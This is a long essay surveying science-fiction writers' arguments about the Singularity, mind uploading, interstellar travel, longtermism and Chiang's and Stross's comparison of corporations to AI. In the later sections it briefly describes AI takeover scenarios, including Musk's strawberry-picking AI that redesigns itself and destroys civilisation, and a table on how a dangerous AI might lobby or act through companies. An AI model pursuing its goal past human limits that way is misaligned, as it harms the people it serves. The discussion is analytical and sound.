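| Brain | Neurons | Largest map that shows individual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | the whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | a whole female brain, and a male's brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons (0.2% of the brain) |
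| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 neurons (0.00007% of the brain) |

Human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of the 16,000 human neurons. The worm's map dates from 1986 and the female fly's from 2024, so the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold in 38 years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. At the same rate of growth, the first complete human map would arrive around 2106. This estimate is weak because it uses only two data points, and the rate could change a great deal.

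The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall of the same proportion would reduce that to about $52 billion, though human neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's and would probably cost more. The images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks, before compression.

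Computing hardware is a smaller obstacle to uploading a mind than scanning the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a model of a human brain would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025, far fewer than the largest AI companies own. Moving data between the chips quickly enough would be harder, and nobody has the brain data the model would need.

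A map of the connections is also not enough. Scientists have had the worm's map for forty years and, as Chiang says, still cannot fully explain the worm's behaviour, although models based on the map reproduce some of its movements. Models of the fly's brain correctly predict how some of its circuits for feeding and grooming respond. To get further, researchers need recordings from living brains, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mammals, physical limits will probably prevent such recordings for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to work out how each human neuron behaved in life from its structure, which they do not yet know how to do. They also don't know how much other factors matter, such as hormones, the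 brain's non-neuronal cells or the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate by Bostrom and the philosopher Anders Sandberg that whole brain emulation has about an even chance of arriving by 2064. Stross wrote that it was unwise to count on uploading in his lifetime, and he would turn 100 in 2064.

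Transhumanists can reply that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money might speed up the research considerably. AI is already helping, since the latest software for tracing neurons makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors as older methods. A superintelligence might finish the work in a few years. But relying on a superintelligence makes uploading depend on the Singularity, so Chiang's and Naam's doubts about self-improving machines apply to uploading too.

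Egan himself thinks uploading is far off but very likely. He told David Conyers in 2009 that it might be absurd to expect people to travel between the stars as data within a century. He thought it equally absurd to expect humanity to flourish for ten thousand years without making itself as robust as uploading would, unless it had found something better.

### Minds without their bodies

Stross suspects that the hardest part of uploading will be the body and its interactions with its surroundings, not the mind. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, that people have an inborn attachment to living nature. He predicts that this attachment would keep drawing uploaded people back to the real world or a perfect imitation of it.

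The usual reply is that anyone able to simulate a brain could simulate a body and a forest too. Moravec took this for granted. He noted that people who float in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and concluded that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body. He estimated that a brain would need less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and the body and its immediate surroundings a thousand times as much. Stross may therefore be right that the body and its surroundings are harder to simulate than the brain, but by Moravec's figures enough computing capacity would solve the problem.

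Some of Stross's critics added that uploads wouldn't have to keep their old senses. People have already learned to use devices that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the tongue, and a simulated brain would have no biological limits on how far it could rewire itself. Uploads could train themselves to perceive data directly, while those who preferred a humanlike life could live in simulated places built for it.

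Moravec thought uploaded people might not be able to stay human, because they would have to earn their memory and computing time in competition with AIs that have no bodies to simulate. He compared a human among them to someone in a deep-diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic ...". To keep up, uploads would first drop the details of their simulated bodies that they never noticed, then replace the parts of their minds that interpret the senses, and finally buy faster ways of thinking from the AIs. He thought the result would be wonderful but could not be called human.

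Stross quotes this passage at length, and it describes a serious problem for anyone who wants to upload in order to survive. Uploads that keep their human minds may be too slow to earn a living, and those that compete successfully may gradually become something no longer human. But the problem comes from Moravec's free market. A society that guaranteed every upload enough computing power to live on would remove most of the pressure to compete.

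Another danger is that uploads would run on somebody else's computer. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the fear that the owner might not have the uploads' interests at heart, and notes that this should worry people more if they believe the upload would really be them. One of Stross's readers had nightmares after reading Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which societies build simulated hells and send the minds of the dead there.

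Robinson objects to the wish for enhancement itself. In 33rd Square's *Kim Stanley Robinson Discusses Utopia, The Singularity and Transhumanism* (2013), he calls transhumanist enhancement "a little weird, greedy and ungrateful" and says that spectacles, cars and trains are enough. Egan has a good answer. He told Conyers that people who moved from a country where women die in childbirth and infections have no cure to one that has solved those problems would laugh if asked whether they missed their "precious human frailty". Robinson does not reject longer lives entirely. He told Nadis, in *Hold the Starships*, that he strongly feels the desire to live longer, and characters in several of his novels live for centuries.

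If minds can live in simulated worlds, we may already live in one. Bostrom argues that one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run many simulations of their ancestors, almost all that could run them choose not to, or most people with experiences like ours are simulated. Stross complains that nobody inside a simulation could test whether they were in one. He also doubts that anyone able to run one would be interested in ancestors as primitive as us, and thinks the idea would make a good basis for a high-tech religion. Moravec, who had suggested something similar in 1992, agreed that we have no way to find out. Stross's complaint about testing is fair against anyone who claims to know that we are simulated, but weaker against Bostrom, whose reasoning people can assess without a test. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect uploading or a Singularity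 soon.

### Holy wars and sudden immortality

Stross expects "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading becomes common. He writes that uploading leaves believers in an immortal soul with two possibilities. If the soul exists, the computer contains either a soulless imitation or a soul cut off from God. But if the upload shows that there was never a soul, then the believer's dead parents are not in heaven, and Stross thinks people would fight to avoid that conclusion.

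But an upload could not show that there was never a soul. It would behave like the original either way, so a believer could call it a clever machine. One religious reader told Stross that Christianity has no basic problem with intelligent beings that lack souls, and that people used to discuss the question in connection with dwarfs. Others pointed out that abortion is widespread and has not destroyed religion, and that uploading might begin in a largely secular country such as Japan. Stross is more convincing when he predicts that some people would call uploading murder because it would involve cutting up a brain. If surgeons did this to a living person, the accusation would be hard to dismiss.

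Egan's worry about uploading is political. A transhumanist once wrote to him that it was criminal for any intelligent person not to work on uploading, and that those who failed to hasten it would have the blood of the dead on their hands. Egan favours universal immortality, but he told Blackford that this attitude was "stupendously naive". He said the upheaval could easily make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park" if cheap uploading arrived within ten years.

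He did not say what form the upheaval would take, but possible causes are easy to imagine. Governments would have to decide whether an upload keeps its property and its vote, and whether two copies get two votes. An employer could copy one good worker a million times and dismiss everybody else. People who could not upload, or whose religion forbade it, would grow old and die while their uploaded neighbours did not.

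The transhumanist's argument is stronger than Egan allows. About 60 million people die each year, while estimates of the deaths from war and mass killing in the twentieth century often fall between 100 and 200 million. If uploading saved everyone, bringing it forward by four years could save more lives than war and mass killing took in that century. But the argument requires that uploads be the same people as the originals, that nearly everyone be able to afford the procedure, and that work done now bring it forward, all of which are doubtful.

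Egan's prediction depends on uploading arriving suddenly and cheaply, which is unlikely given the state of brain mapping. Researchers would probably emulate a mouse long before a person, and the first human upload might cost billions of dollars, so governments would have years of warning. They might not have that long if a superintelligence developed the technology.

### *Aurora* and the planet we have

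Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015) is about leaving Earth, a different way of escaping human limits. Around 2,000 people spend about 170 years travelling to Tau Ceti, a star 12 light years away, in a ship with 24 enclosed habitats that reproduce the Earth's climates. Robinson makes his case against leaving through a series of breakdowns on the ship. Unexpected chemical reactions use up essential elements, bacteria evolve faster than the people and large animals, and each generation does worse on intelligence tests than the last.

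When the travellers arrive, they try to settle a moon that has oxygen and seems lifeless, but something like a prion, an infectious protein, kills many of the first settlers. One character concludes that every habitable world must be either alive and poisonous, or dead. Dead worlds would take thousands of years to make livable. Some of the crew stay to try, while the others turn back and nearly starve before they learn to survive the journey in cold sleep. On Earth, the survivors join people rebuilding beaches lost to the rising sea.

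Robinson told Nadis in 2019 that the book "does fairly sum up my views". He makes the same case in his Scientific American article *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?* An ark has to be small enough to accelerate but large enough to recycle everything its passengers need. The passengers depend on bacteria that evolved under the Earth's gravity, magnetic field and sunlight, and no one can be sure which of these the bacteria can do without. The passengers' descendants would be subjects in an experiment they never agreed to join.

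He is less consistent about whether starflight is impossible. In the essay he says it is "not an outright impossibility", and Kimon (2016), in *There Is No Planet B!*, quotes him saying it might be a project for the year 5000. But he told Nadis he did not believe any future technology could solve some of the problems in *Aurora*.

The novel cannot show that these problems are unsolvable, because Robinson decided what would go wrong. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford complains of a "stacked deck". He argues that no competent biologist would mistake that much oxygen for a leftover from the moon's formation, and that a disease could hardly evolve on a world without other life. He adds that cold sleep becomes available just in time to save the main characters but too late to spare them the worst of the voyage.

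In *A Science Critique of Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson*, Baxter, James Benford and Miller (2015) assess the novel's science. (James Benford, like his brother Gregory, is a physicist.) They find the problems with closed ecologies credible and think these may be a greater obstacle than propulsion. If anything, they think Robinson is too optimistic about the wilderness areas, which cover about half a square kilometre in each habitat, when a single wolf pack may need 35. They find the prion implausible, because prions work by misfolding other proteins and the moon seems to have none. They also say that cold sleep undermines Robinson's argument, because the colonists could have avoided most of their troubles by waiting for it.

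Robinson exaggerates the danger of the destination, but his other mistakes make the trip there and back look easier than it is. Baxter and colleagues estimate that the laser that launches the ship would need about 100,000 terawatts, more than 5,000 times the power humanity uses today. On its return, the ship reaches the solar system at 3% of the speed of light and slows down by swinging past the Sun and planets, but it would have to lose about 99% of that speed on the first pass to avoid flying straight out again.

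Stephen Ashworth, whose reply to Robinson's essay appears in *Aurora critiques*, finds an error in the dilemma about size. Robinson says that a bigger ark needs proportionally more fuel in order to stop. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a ship's mass with fuel to its mass without as

e^(Δv / u),

where Δv is the change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. The size of the ship does not appear. Stopping from a tenth of the speed of light with exhaust at 7% of the speed of light takes a ratio of about 4.2, so fuel makes up 76% of the mass of a large ship or a small one. A larger ark still needs more fuel in total, so it costs more, but it is no less able to stop.

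Ashworth also argues that Robinson has the order of events wrong. He expects people to live for centuries in thousands of artificial colonies around the Sun before anyone leaves for another star. Travellers from such colonies would not need an Earthlike planet, because they could build more colonies from asteroids when they arrived. The ship he proposes would carry about a thousand people at 2% of the speed of light and take some 600 years to reach Tau Ceti. It would need energy equal to nearly 200 years of the world's present industrial consumption, which he thinks a civilisation spread across the solar system could supply.

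This reply assumes that people can keep closed ecologies healthy for centuries, which Robinson doubts. But colonies near Earth could get help when something failed, and Robinson recommends a long trial of an ark in orbit around the Sun. The two men mostly disagree about how that trial, which nobody has run, would turn out.

Benford answers the point about unwilling descendants by saying that emigrants have seldom consulted their descendants. That is true, but children on an ark, unlike those of most emigrants, could not eventually move somewhere else.

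Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reviewed the arguments about space colonisation and found that people who publish on interstellar settlement generally think it feasible. He suggested that perhaps only believers are excited enough to write about it. He also reported that Stross, a sceptic, thinks people are likely to colonise the stars if they develop advanced AI and robotics.

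Moravec would agree with much of what Robinson says about bodies. *Pigs in Cyberspace* opens by saying that humans, being adapted to the Earth, are badly equipped to explore the universe, and concludes that machines and uploaded minds will do it. Egan told Conyers that settling other worlds would be far easier without our traditional bodies, and that he prefers to write about space travel as a form of communication rather than as shipping "bulky, delicate freight". Software needs no crops or gut bacteria, and it can be switched off during a long voyage. Robinson's ecological argument is strong against sending people in arks, but it does not apply to software travellers. To rule them out, he has to rely on his claim that uploading misrepresents the brain, which he has defended much less fully.

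## The argument that the Singularity is a religious belief

Robinson also explains belief in uploading and starflight as a substitute for religion. In the interview on e-flux Conversations, he says people like to think of humanity as transcendent. Once they give up on a religious afterlife, "the species going cosmic is the secular replacement for that religious yearning", and the hope of living on inside a computer meets the same need. He cites Scientology and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, as examples of what happens when people take bad science fiction too seriously. He also says flatly that there will be no Singularity.

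Robinson's theory is about believers' motives, and it could be right or wrong whether or not uploading works. It also fits some hopes that he shares. He recommends health for all and utopia as better stories to believe in, but someone who has lost faith in heaven might long for utopia too. To distinguish his good stories from his bad ones, he has to return to his claims about brains and ecosystems.

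Other novelists have also compared the Singularity to religion. *SciFi Master Greg Bear* (Danaylov, 2014) reports that Bear called it "the Secular Apotheosis", a way for people to become gods without religion.

### The rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift the faithful into the sky and leave everyone else to face the end of the world. People usually credit the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, but *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) quotes his wording in *The Cassini Division* (1998) as "the Rapture for nerds".

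MacLeod probably didn't invent the phrase, and the first person to use it remains unknown. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion with readers, Stross said MacLeod had told him he got it from somewhere else. Stross could not remember where, and nobody else in the discussion mentioned a use before 1998.

MacLeod gave the joke to a character with reason to be hostile. The Cassini Division is a military force that protects Earth and its colonies from post-humans called the Outwarders. Glenn (2020), in *Best 1998 Adventures (8)*, describes them as godlike beings whose goals the humans cannot understand. The socialist heroine mocks them while her side prepares to attack first. Shalizi loved the book but could not decide whether the heroine was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. Hanson (2000),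 in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told his fellow extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" and was interested to learn what MacLeod considered their worst crimes.

In 2012 Doctorow and Stross used the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" as the title of a comic novel. Book Beat's *Rapture of the Nerds* describes the novel's hero, Huw, as a Welsh technophobe who is one of about a billion people left on Earth. Everyone else has uploaded to a cloud of machinery around the Sun, which occasionally sends Earth plans for disastrous new technologies. Huw serves on a jury that helps protect the planet from them.

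In both novels, the Singularity has already happened. MacLeod, Doctorow and Stross were making fun of an attitude, and a reader who knows only the phrase "rapture of the nerds" could easily think they were more dismissive than they were. Doctorow described the tone of his novel with Stross as "measured ambivalence" and said that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they did its promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said that uploading to "AI heaven" would be kind of cool.

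### How close the resemblance is

Critics see several features of apocalyptic religion in the forecasts.

| Religious belief | Nearest counterpart in the forecasts | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| The end is coming soon | Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | He later listed signs that would show he was wrong |
| History as we know it will stop | Nobody can foresee events after the Singularity | Prophets usually describe what comes afterwards |
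| God will save a chosen few | Some people will upload, or freeze their heads in time | A place depends on money and technology, not on faith or virtue |
| The saved will live for ever | An upload need never age | It would die if nobody looked after the computers |
| A higher being will judge everyone | A superintelligence will decide what happens to humanity | It might not care who had been good |

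The last difference counts against the view that the forecasts only offer comfort. Good came to suspect that ultraintelligent machines would bring extinction, and Vinge found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. However, many religions also predict disasters, and people may enjoy belonging to the small group that sees one coming.

A reader in the 2012 discussion quoted a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die. Kelly took this as a sign of wishful thinking. Good was 61 in 1978, the year he guessed, and Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been about 85 in 2030, the last date he gave. But Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100, when he would be about 134, at only a little over one half, and Egan thinks uploading very likely but does not expect to live to see it. Kelly's "always" is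 therefore too strong, and neither Good nor Vinge promised a utopia. Kelly's suspicion is more reasonable when people predict immortality within their own lifetimes.

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute argued in 2011 that belief in the Singularity is a form of fideism, the view that faith does not need support from reason. In *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a reader on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, replied that fideists think evidence is unnecessary, whereas most Singularitarians think they have some. The reader argued that if this evidence is poor, Singularitarians are mistaken but still not fideists.

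In *dude you broke the future* (2018), the text of a 2017 talk, Charles Stross said of the Singularity that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion", and that as a vehement atheist he was giving it up as a way to explain the world. He expected "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", which would be no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. But a 737 flies much faster than a seagull and carries far more, so the comparison gives good reason to expect machines to think differently from people, but no reason to expect them to be less capable. Self-improving tools that nobody can understand would also be a large part of what Vinge predicted.

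### Stross on Fyodorov

In the summer of 2011, about a week after his three arguments against the Singularity, Stross posted an essay called "Federov's Rapture" to draw attention to what he called one of the taproots of extropian thought, the writings of Nikolai Fyodorov. Fyodorov was a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. Tolstoy considered him a saint and his programme "not devoid of sense", according to a review quoted in *Odd Russian thoughts to sympathise with* (2013).

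Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* reprints much of Stross's summary of Fyodorov's ideas. Fyodorov believed that evolution had a purpose, that humanity was moving towards perfection, and that death was the clearest sign it was not yet perfect. He thought a war on death would unite people against a common enemy, and that they would win it by making everyone immortal and resurrecting the dead. People who truly loved their ancestors, in his view, had a duty to raise them literally. They would all need somewhere to live, so he also proposed colonising the oceans and space, and eventually filling the cosmos with life.

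Stross asked, without reaching a conclusion, whether transhumanism was a rational secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity", and whether the answer should affect anyone's view of its validity (Boing Boing, 2011).

Most of the LessWrong readers were not persuaded by the argument. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another pointed out that admirers of the Enlightenment are not antisemites just because the Enlightenment owes something to the Protestant Reformation and Martin Luther wrote viciously against Jews. Even a reader who had little sympathy for transhumanism found the history interesting but considered the argument guilt by association.

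Whether Fyodorov influenced transhumanism is also uncertain. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, was cautious about claiming any real influence, but still found the likeness worth studying because it draws attention to what transhumanists want and not only to whether they can have it. An 1884 French novel about a man who prefers artifice to nature has some of the same attitudes, but the writer doubted that any leading transhumanist got them from it.

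Even proof of influence would not affect much of the Singularity argument. Fyodorov wanted to abolish death, but Good's argument is about machines that design better machines, and Good could have made it even if nobody had ever hoped for immortality. Fyodorov's career does support Robinson in one way. He died in 1903, long before computers or spacecraft existed, so progress in computing or rocketry cannot have led him to expect universal immortality and a populated cosmos. People evidently want these things whether or not they have good evidence that they are possible.

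### *Zendegi*

Greg Egan has used his fiction to attack believers in the Singularity. *Zendegi* (2010) is set in Iran in 2012 and 2027, and its heroine, Nasim, is a scientist who uses brain scans to make partial copies of people for a virtual-reality game. *Greg Egan’s 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* quotes several satirical passages. In one, a stranger named Nate Caplan comes to Nasim's door, announces that his IQ is 160, and offers her half a million dollars to upload him before anyone else. He recommends his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, as "the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

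The novel's targets are easy to recognise. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* identifies the novel's blog as Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project stands for Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science-fiction book ever written.

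The Project tells a billionaire named Churchland that its AI will improve itself until, within weeks or even hours, it has "truly God-like powers". He gives the Project his fortune, hoping to live forever, but dies. The Project spends five billion dollars on "padded salaries and empty verbiage", and 15 years later its spokesman is still promising success within five years.

Egan also suggests how an intelligent person could come to believe this. Other enthusiasts, who treated every obstacle as a mere technical problem, had already convinced Churchland that he could soon upload himself. Once he was used to ignoring some practical difficulties, ignoring all of them was a small step. The same point applies to anyone who quotes a date for uploading without asking how researchers will scan the brain.

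The novel represents the real believers' views less fairly. Its spokesman says that each machine in the series will "by definition" be kinder and more intelligent than the last, but Yudkowsky's main argument was that kindness would not come automatically and that a careless project could kill everyone. Egan may also prove to have been too sceptical about progress. In the novel, the Project has built nothing by 2027, whereas real AI companies had systems that could prove famous theorems by the end of 2026, though none had built a godlike AI.

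Egan criticizes people who want immortality so much that they persuade themselves it is nearly here, but he doesn't object to uploading itself. In his novel *Zendegi*, a dying journalist asks Nasim for a partial copy of himself to help bring up his son, which leads to what Strange Horizons calls "survival by proxy". According to an encyclopedia article on the novel, Nasim finally decides that uploading a whole person is a noble goal but that producing an "abridged, mutilated" one is not.

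### "Death and the Gorgon"

*Death and the Gorgon* (Egan 2024), published fourteen years later, is much harsher. Beth, a sheriff in Colorado, investigates an old mine's collapse, which killed a guard and thawed 107 frozen heads. Some of the heads belonged to winners of a lottery that pays for terminally ill people to be frozen, run by a charity called Optimized Giving. Beth discovers that the winners earned their places by shooting people. The charity raises money by selling murders, and it uses killers with no criminal record, no connection to the victim and not long to live.

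Beth compares the charity's online forums to the religious schools where a Taliban commander boasted that he could find boys willing to become suicide bombers. In both places, people learn that if they do as they are told, they will wake up in paradise after they die. One lottery entrant has calculated that he will receive 72 habitable planets, which matches the number of virgins in popular accounts of Islamic martyrdom. A professor who usually studies violent extremists calls people who leave the movement "apostates", because they have escaped a worldview that explains everything.

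The most sympathetic believer is Anna, who at 15 was a lively, sceptical girl interested in astronomy and the cello. Peer pressure, slogans and "the phony gravitas of trillions of future deaths averted" wore her down. She later develops cancer and takes out a gun in front of a bar in Dallas. Beth stops her and takes the gun, and Anna asks, "How will I get to the future now?"

In *Zendegi* the believers waste their money, but here they kill for their beliefs. Egan implies that the followers are frightened and need hope, and that the leaders will use any means for a large enough end. When the charity's agent recruits an assassin, he says that the murder will make the future bigger by a fraction, and that even the tiniest fraction is enormous.

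### Small probabilities and very large numbers

The agent's reasoning is a parody of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is among the most important things people can do. In the story, the charity expects as many as 10⁵⁶ people to live in the future if humanity spreads through space. Its supporters estimate the probability and the harm of unlikely disasters, multiply the two, and treat the answer as a reliable guide to action. Egan complains that they have "plucked out of the air" the numbers they started with.

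Suppose that a donation raises the chance of reaching that future by one in 10⁴⁰. The expected gain is then 10¹⁶ lives, or roughly 85,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. If the true figure is one in 10⁶⁰, the expected gain is a ten-thousandth of a life. No observation could show which figure is closer to the truth, so the conclusion depends on which probability a person chooses.

Beth's second objection is that the charity cannot control the next trillion years, and that its attempts to do so will backfire. She compares the charity's plan to one she had as a small child, when she thought she could beat the speed of light by swinging a very long rope around her head. Within weeks she realized that nobody could control a rope a million miles long, years before a teacher explained why physics forbids it. The donation may be as likely to do harm as good, in which case its expected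 value is zero, however many people the future might hold.

Both objections are strong against plans for settling other galaxies, but the first is weaker against concern about AI. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 1%, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 80 million, more than die from all causes in a year. This calculation doesn't count future people or depend on a tiny probability. The 1% is still a guess, and a sceptic may think it far too high. But at a tenth of that, the expected toll would still be eight million, so uncertainty about the number is not enough to dismiss the concern. Beth's rope remains a good reason to ask whether a particular charity can reduce the danger.

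### Davis's reply

In *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, Zack Davis, who admits to belonging to the subculture that Egan attacks, concedes a great deal to him. Optimized Giving is clearly the longtermist wing of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, and Davis thinks the movement deserves satire. He agrees that it does not regard climate change as a threat to humanity's existence. The apostates' anger about "the hubris, the deception, and the waste of money" matched his own experience.

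Davis also sees some truth in the murder plot. Effective altruist organisations do not sell killings, but they accepted money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out to get rich to give to such causes and whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, turned out to be a huge fraud. Davis anticipates the objection that the recipients did not know about the fraud, and replies that most members of Egan's charity would not have known about the murders either.

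Davis's main criticism is that Egan dismisses ideas without refuting them. Egan's narrator describes AI takeover, the simulation argument and the danger of losing the galaxy to aliens as "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction", and says that a bright teenager could have had fun puncturing them. Davis answers that an idea does not become false because novelists used it first, and that saying a criticism could exist is different from having one.

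The clichés also have arguments behind them. Davis takes the line about aliens to refer to a theory by Hanson and colleagues about why we see no alien civilisations. If some civilisations expand very fast, they are visible only briefly before they arrive, so most observers, like us, would see none. The theory may be wrong, but Egan's narrator gives no reason to think so.

Davis corrects the story's account of longtermism, in which the charity treats any delay in colonising space as equivalent to murder. He considers this a rather uncharitable summary of a paper by Bostrom, who concluded that making sure humanity survives to colonise space matters more than doing it quickly. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses everything. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth ten million years of delay.

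The story ends with Beth's remark about bringing down "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent". Davis finds it strange that Egan chose belief in powerful AI as the mark of a fool. The software people in Egan's *Diaspora* live 800 times faster than people with bodies, and Davis thinks they could easily have won a war against the embodied people. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chalmers, who are hard to dismiss as dupes, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

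In a footnote, Davis concedes that satire may be the wrong place for counterarguments, which take up space and slow the plot. He also calls the rope a substantive point. Both judgments are fair. Egan shows convincingly how a group could draw in someone like Anna and use very large numbers to excuse terrible acts, but a group with true beliefs could do both too.

### When a resemblance is evidence

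Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The astronomer and science-fiction writer Fred Hoyle committed something close to it. He disliked the theory that the universe had a beginning, partly because it reminded him of the Book of Genesis, and one of its originators, Georges Lemaître, was a Catholic priest. The theory did resemble Genesis, but in 1965 astronomers announced that they had detected the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

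The comparison with religion can still matter to someone who cannot check the arguments and relies on what other people think. Suppose a well-informed person would accept a forecast 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Learning that she accepts it multiplies the odds in its favour by four, which raises a 50% chance to 80%. If she longs for it to come true, she might accept a true forecast 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. Learning that she accepts it then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 60%.

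If someone would believe the forecast just as readily whether it was true or false, their belief is not evidence for or against it. Critics go too far when they argue that the forecast is false because people believe it out of a wish for it to be true, and Robinson's flat denial of a Singularity needs other support.

Good's four steps would be just as strong or weak if a pessimist had written them. However, many arguments about the future contain estimates that readers have to take on trust, such as Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as one of ordinary ability. Wishful thinking can affect such a guess even when the logic is sound, so readers have reason to ask who made it and whether anyone has measured it since.

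Wishful thinking is most likely to distort predictions about personal survival. Someone afraid of death has an obvious motive to believe that uploading will arrive in time, but much less motive to believe that AI will soon design better chips. Critics have wishes too. Robinson wants people to remain responsible for their own history, and many people would find it comforting to hear that no machine will ever surpass them. If wishful thinking is a reason to discount Kurzweil's confidence, it is also a reason to discount that of his critics.

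## The argument that corporations are the real danger

Robinson and Egan suggest that people believe in immortality through technology because they want it. Ted Chiang offers a similar explanation for why people in the technology industry fear superintelligence. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (BuzzFeed News, 2017), he argues that the machine they imagine behaves like the companies they work for.

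### The strawberry picker

Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to do it better, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. The AI has no malice, and human extinction is a side effect of growing more strawberries. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd but many technologists take it seriously, perhaps because they are used to organisations that work this way. Every start-up would like to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and gain a monopoly.

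Chiang says that when Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". In his view, nothing about superintelligence requires it to take this form. The idea is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand.

He had once found it odd that these imaginary AIs could outwit all of humanity but never asked whether their plan was a good idea, which almost every adult has done. Psychologists call the ability to recognise one's own condition "insight". He then realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the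 payments from their earnings.

Chiang thinks the technologists' fears of AI are probably genuine. If their warnings were a trick to distract the public from how companies sell personal data, he says, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would be giving the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was not worried about AI. Chiang thinks the fears reveal more about the people who have them than about AI, and that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He was far more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wanted companies to "wake up" to the consequences of what they do.

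His point about insight does not work as an objection to the scenario. A reader quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, pointed out that an AI that wanted only strawberries could reflect on its plan and conclude that nothing could be better. Reflection stops most people from doing terrible things because they also care about other things. Karl Schroeder made a similar point in 2011 when he called values the driver and consciousness the passenger.

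### Slow AIs

Charles Stross made the same comparison that month in *dude you broke the future*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Germany. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and said they had arrived between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 Britain began letting people register a company for a fee; previously they had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

When an audience member asked whether he meant this literally, Stross answered, "Almost literally." He cited the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person in a closed room answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Stross described a company as a group of people in a box who take in questions and send out answers, and he thought it made little difference whether people or software followed the rules inside.

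The comparison rests on several features of companies, some of which carry over to software better than others.

| What Stross says about companies | How well it applies to a dangerous AI |
|---|---|
| They must bring in revenue, whatever else they aim to do | An AI might have a single goal, whereas a company also has its stated purpose and the wishes of whoever is in charge |
| Their employees are replaceable, like the cells of a body | Employees can object, resign or talk to reporters, but copies of one program would probably all act alike |
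| The law treats them as persons that can outlive their founders | An AI has no such legal standing and would have to act through people or companies |
| They lobby for laws that suit them, and sometimes pay bribes | An AI that was good at persuading people could do this too |
| They swallow each other, and a typical large American company now lasts under 20 years, down from 60 in the 1950s | An AI far ahead of its rivals might have nothing to fear from them |
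| They change faster than regulators can respond | Software can change faster still |

Stross's main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses that depend on it. Road accidents were killing about 1.25 million people a year, or roughly one person in 6,000, as a side effect of selling cars. He credits governments with making cars much safer. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, and seat belts were not standard in the 1950s.

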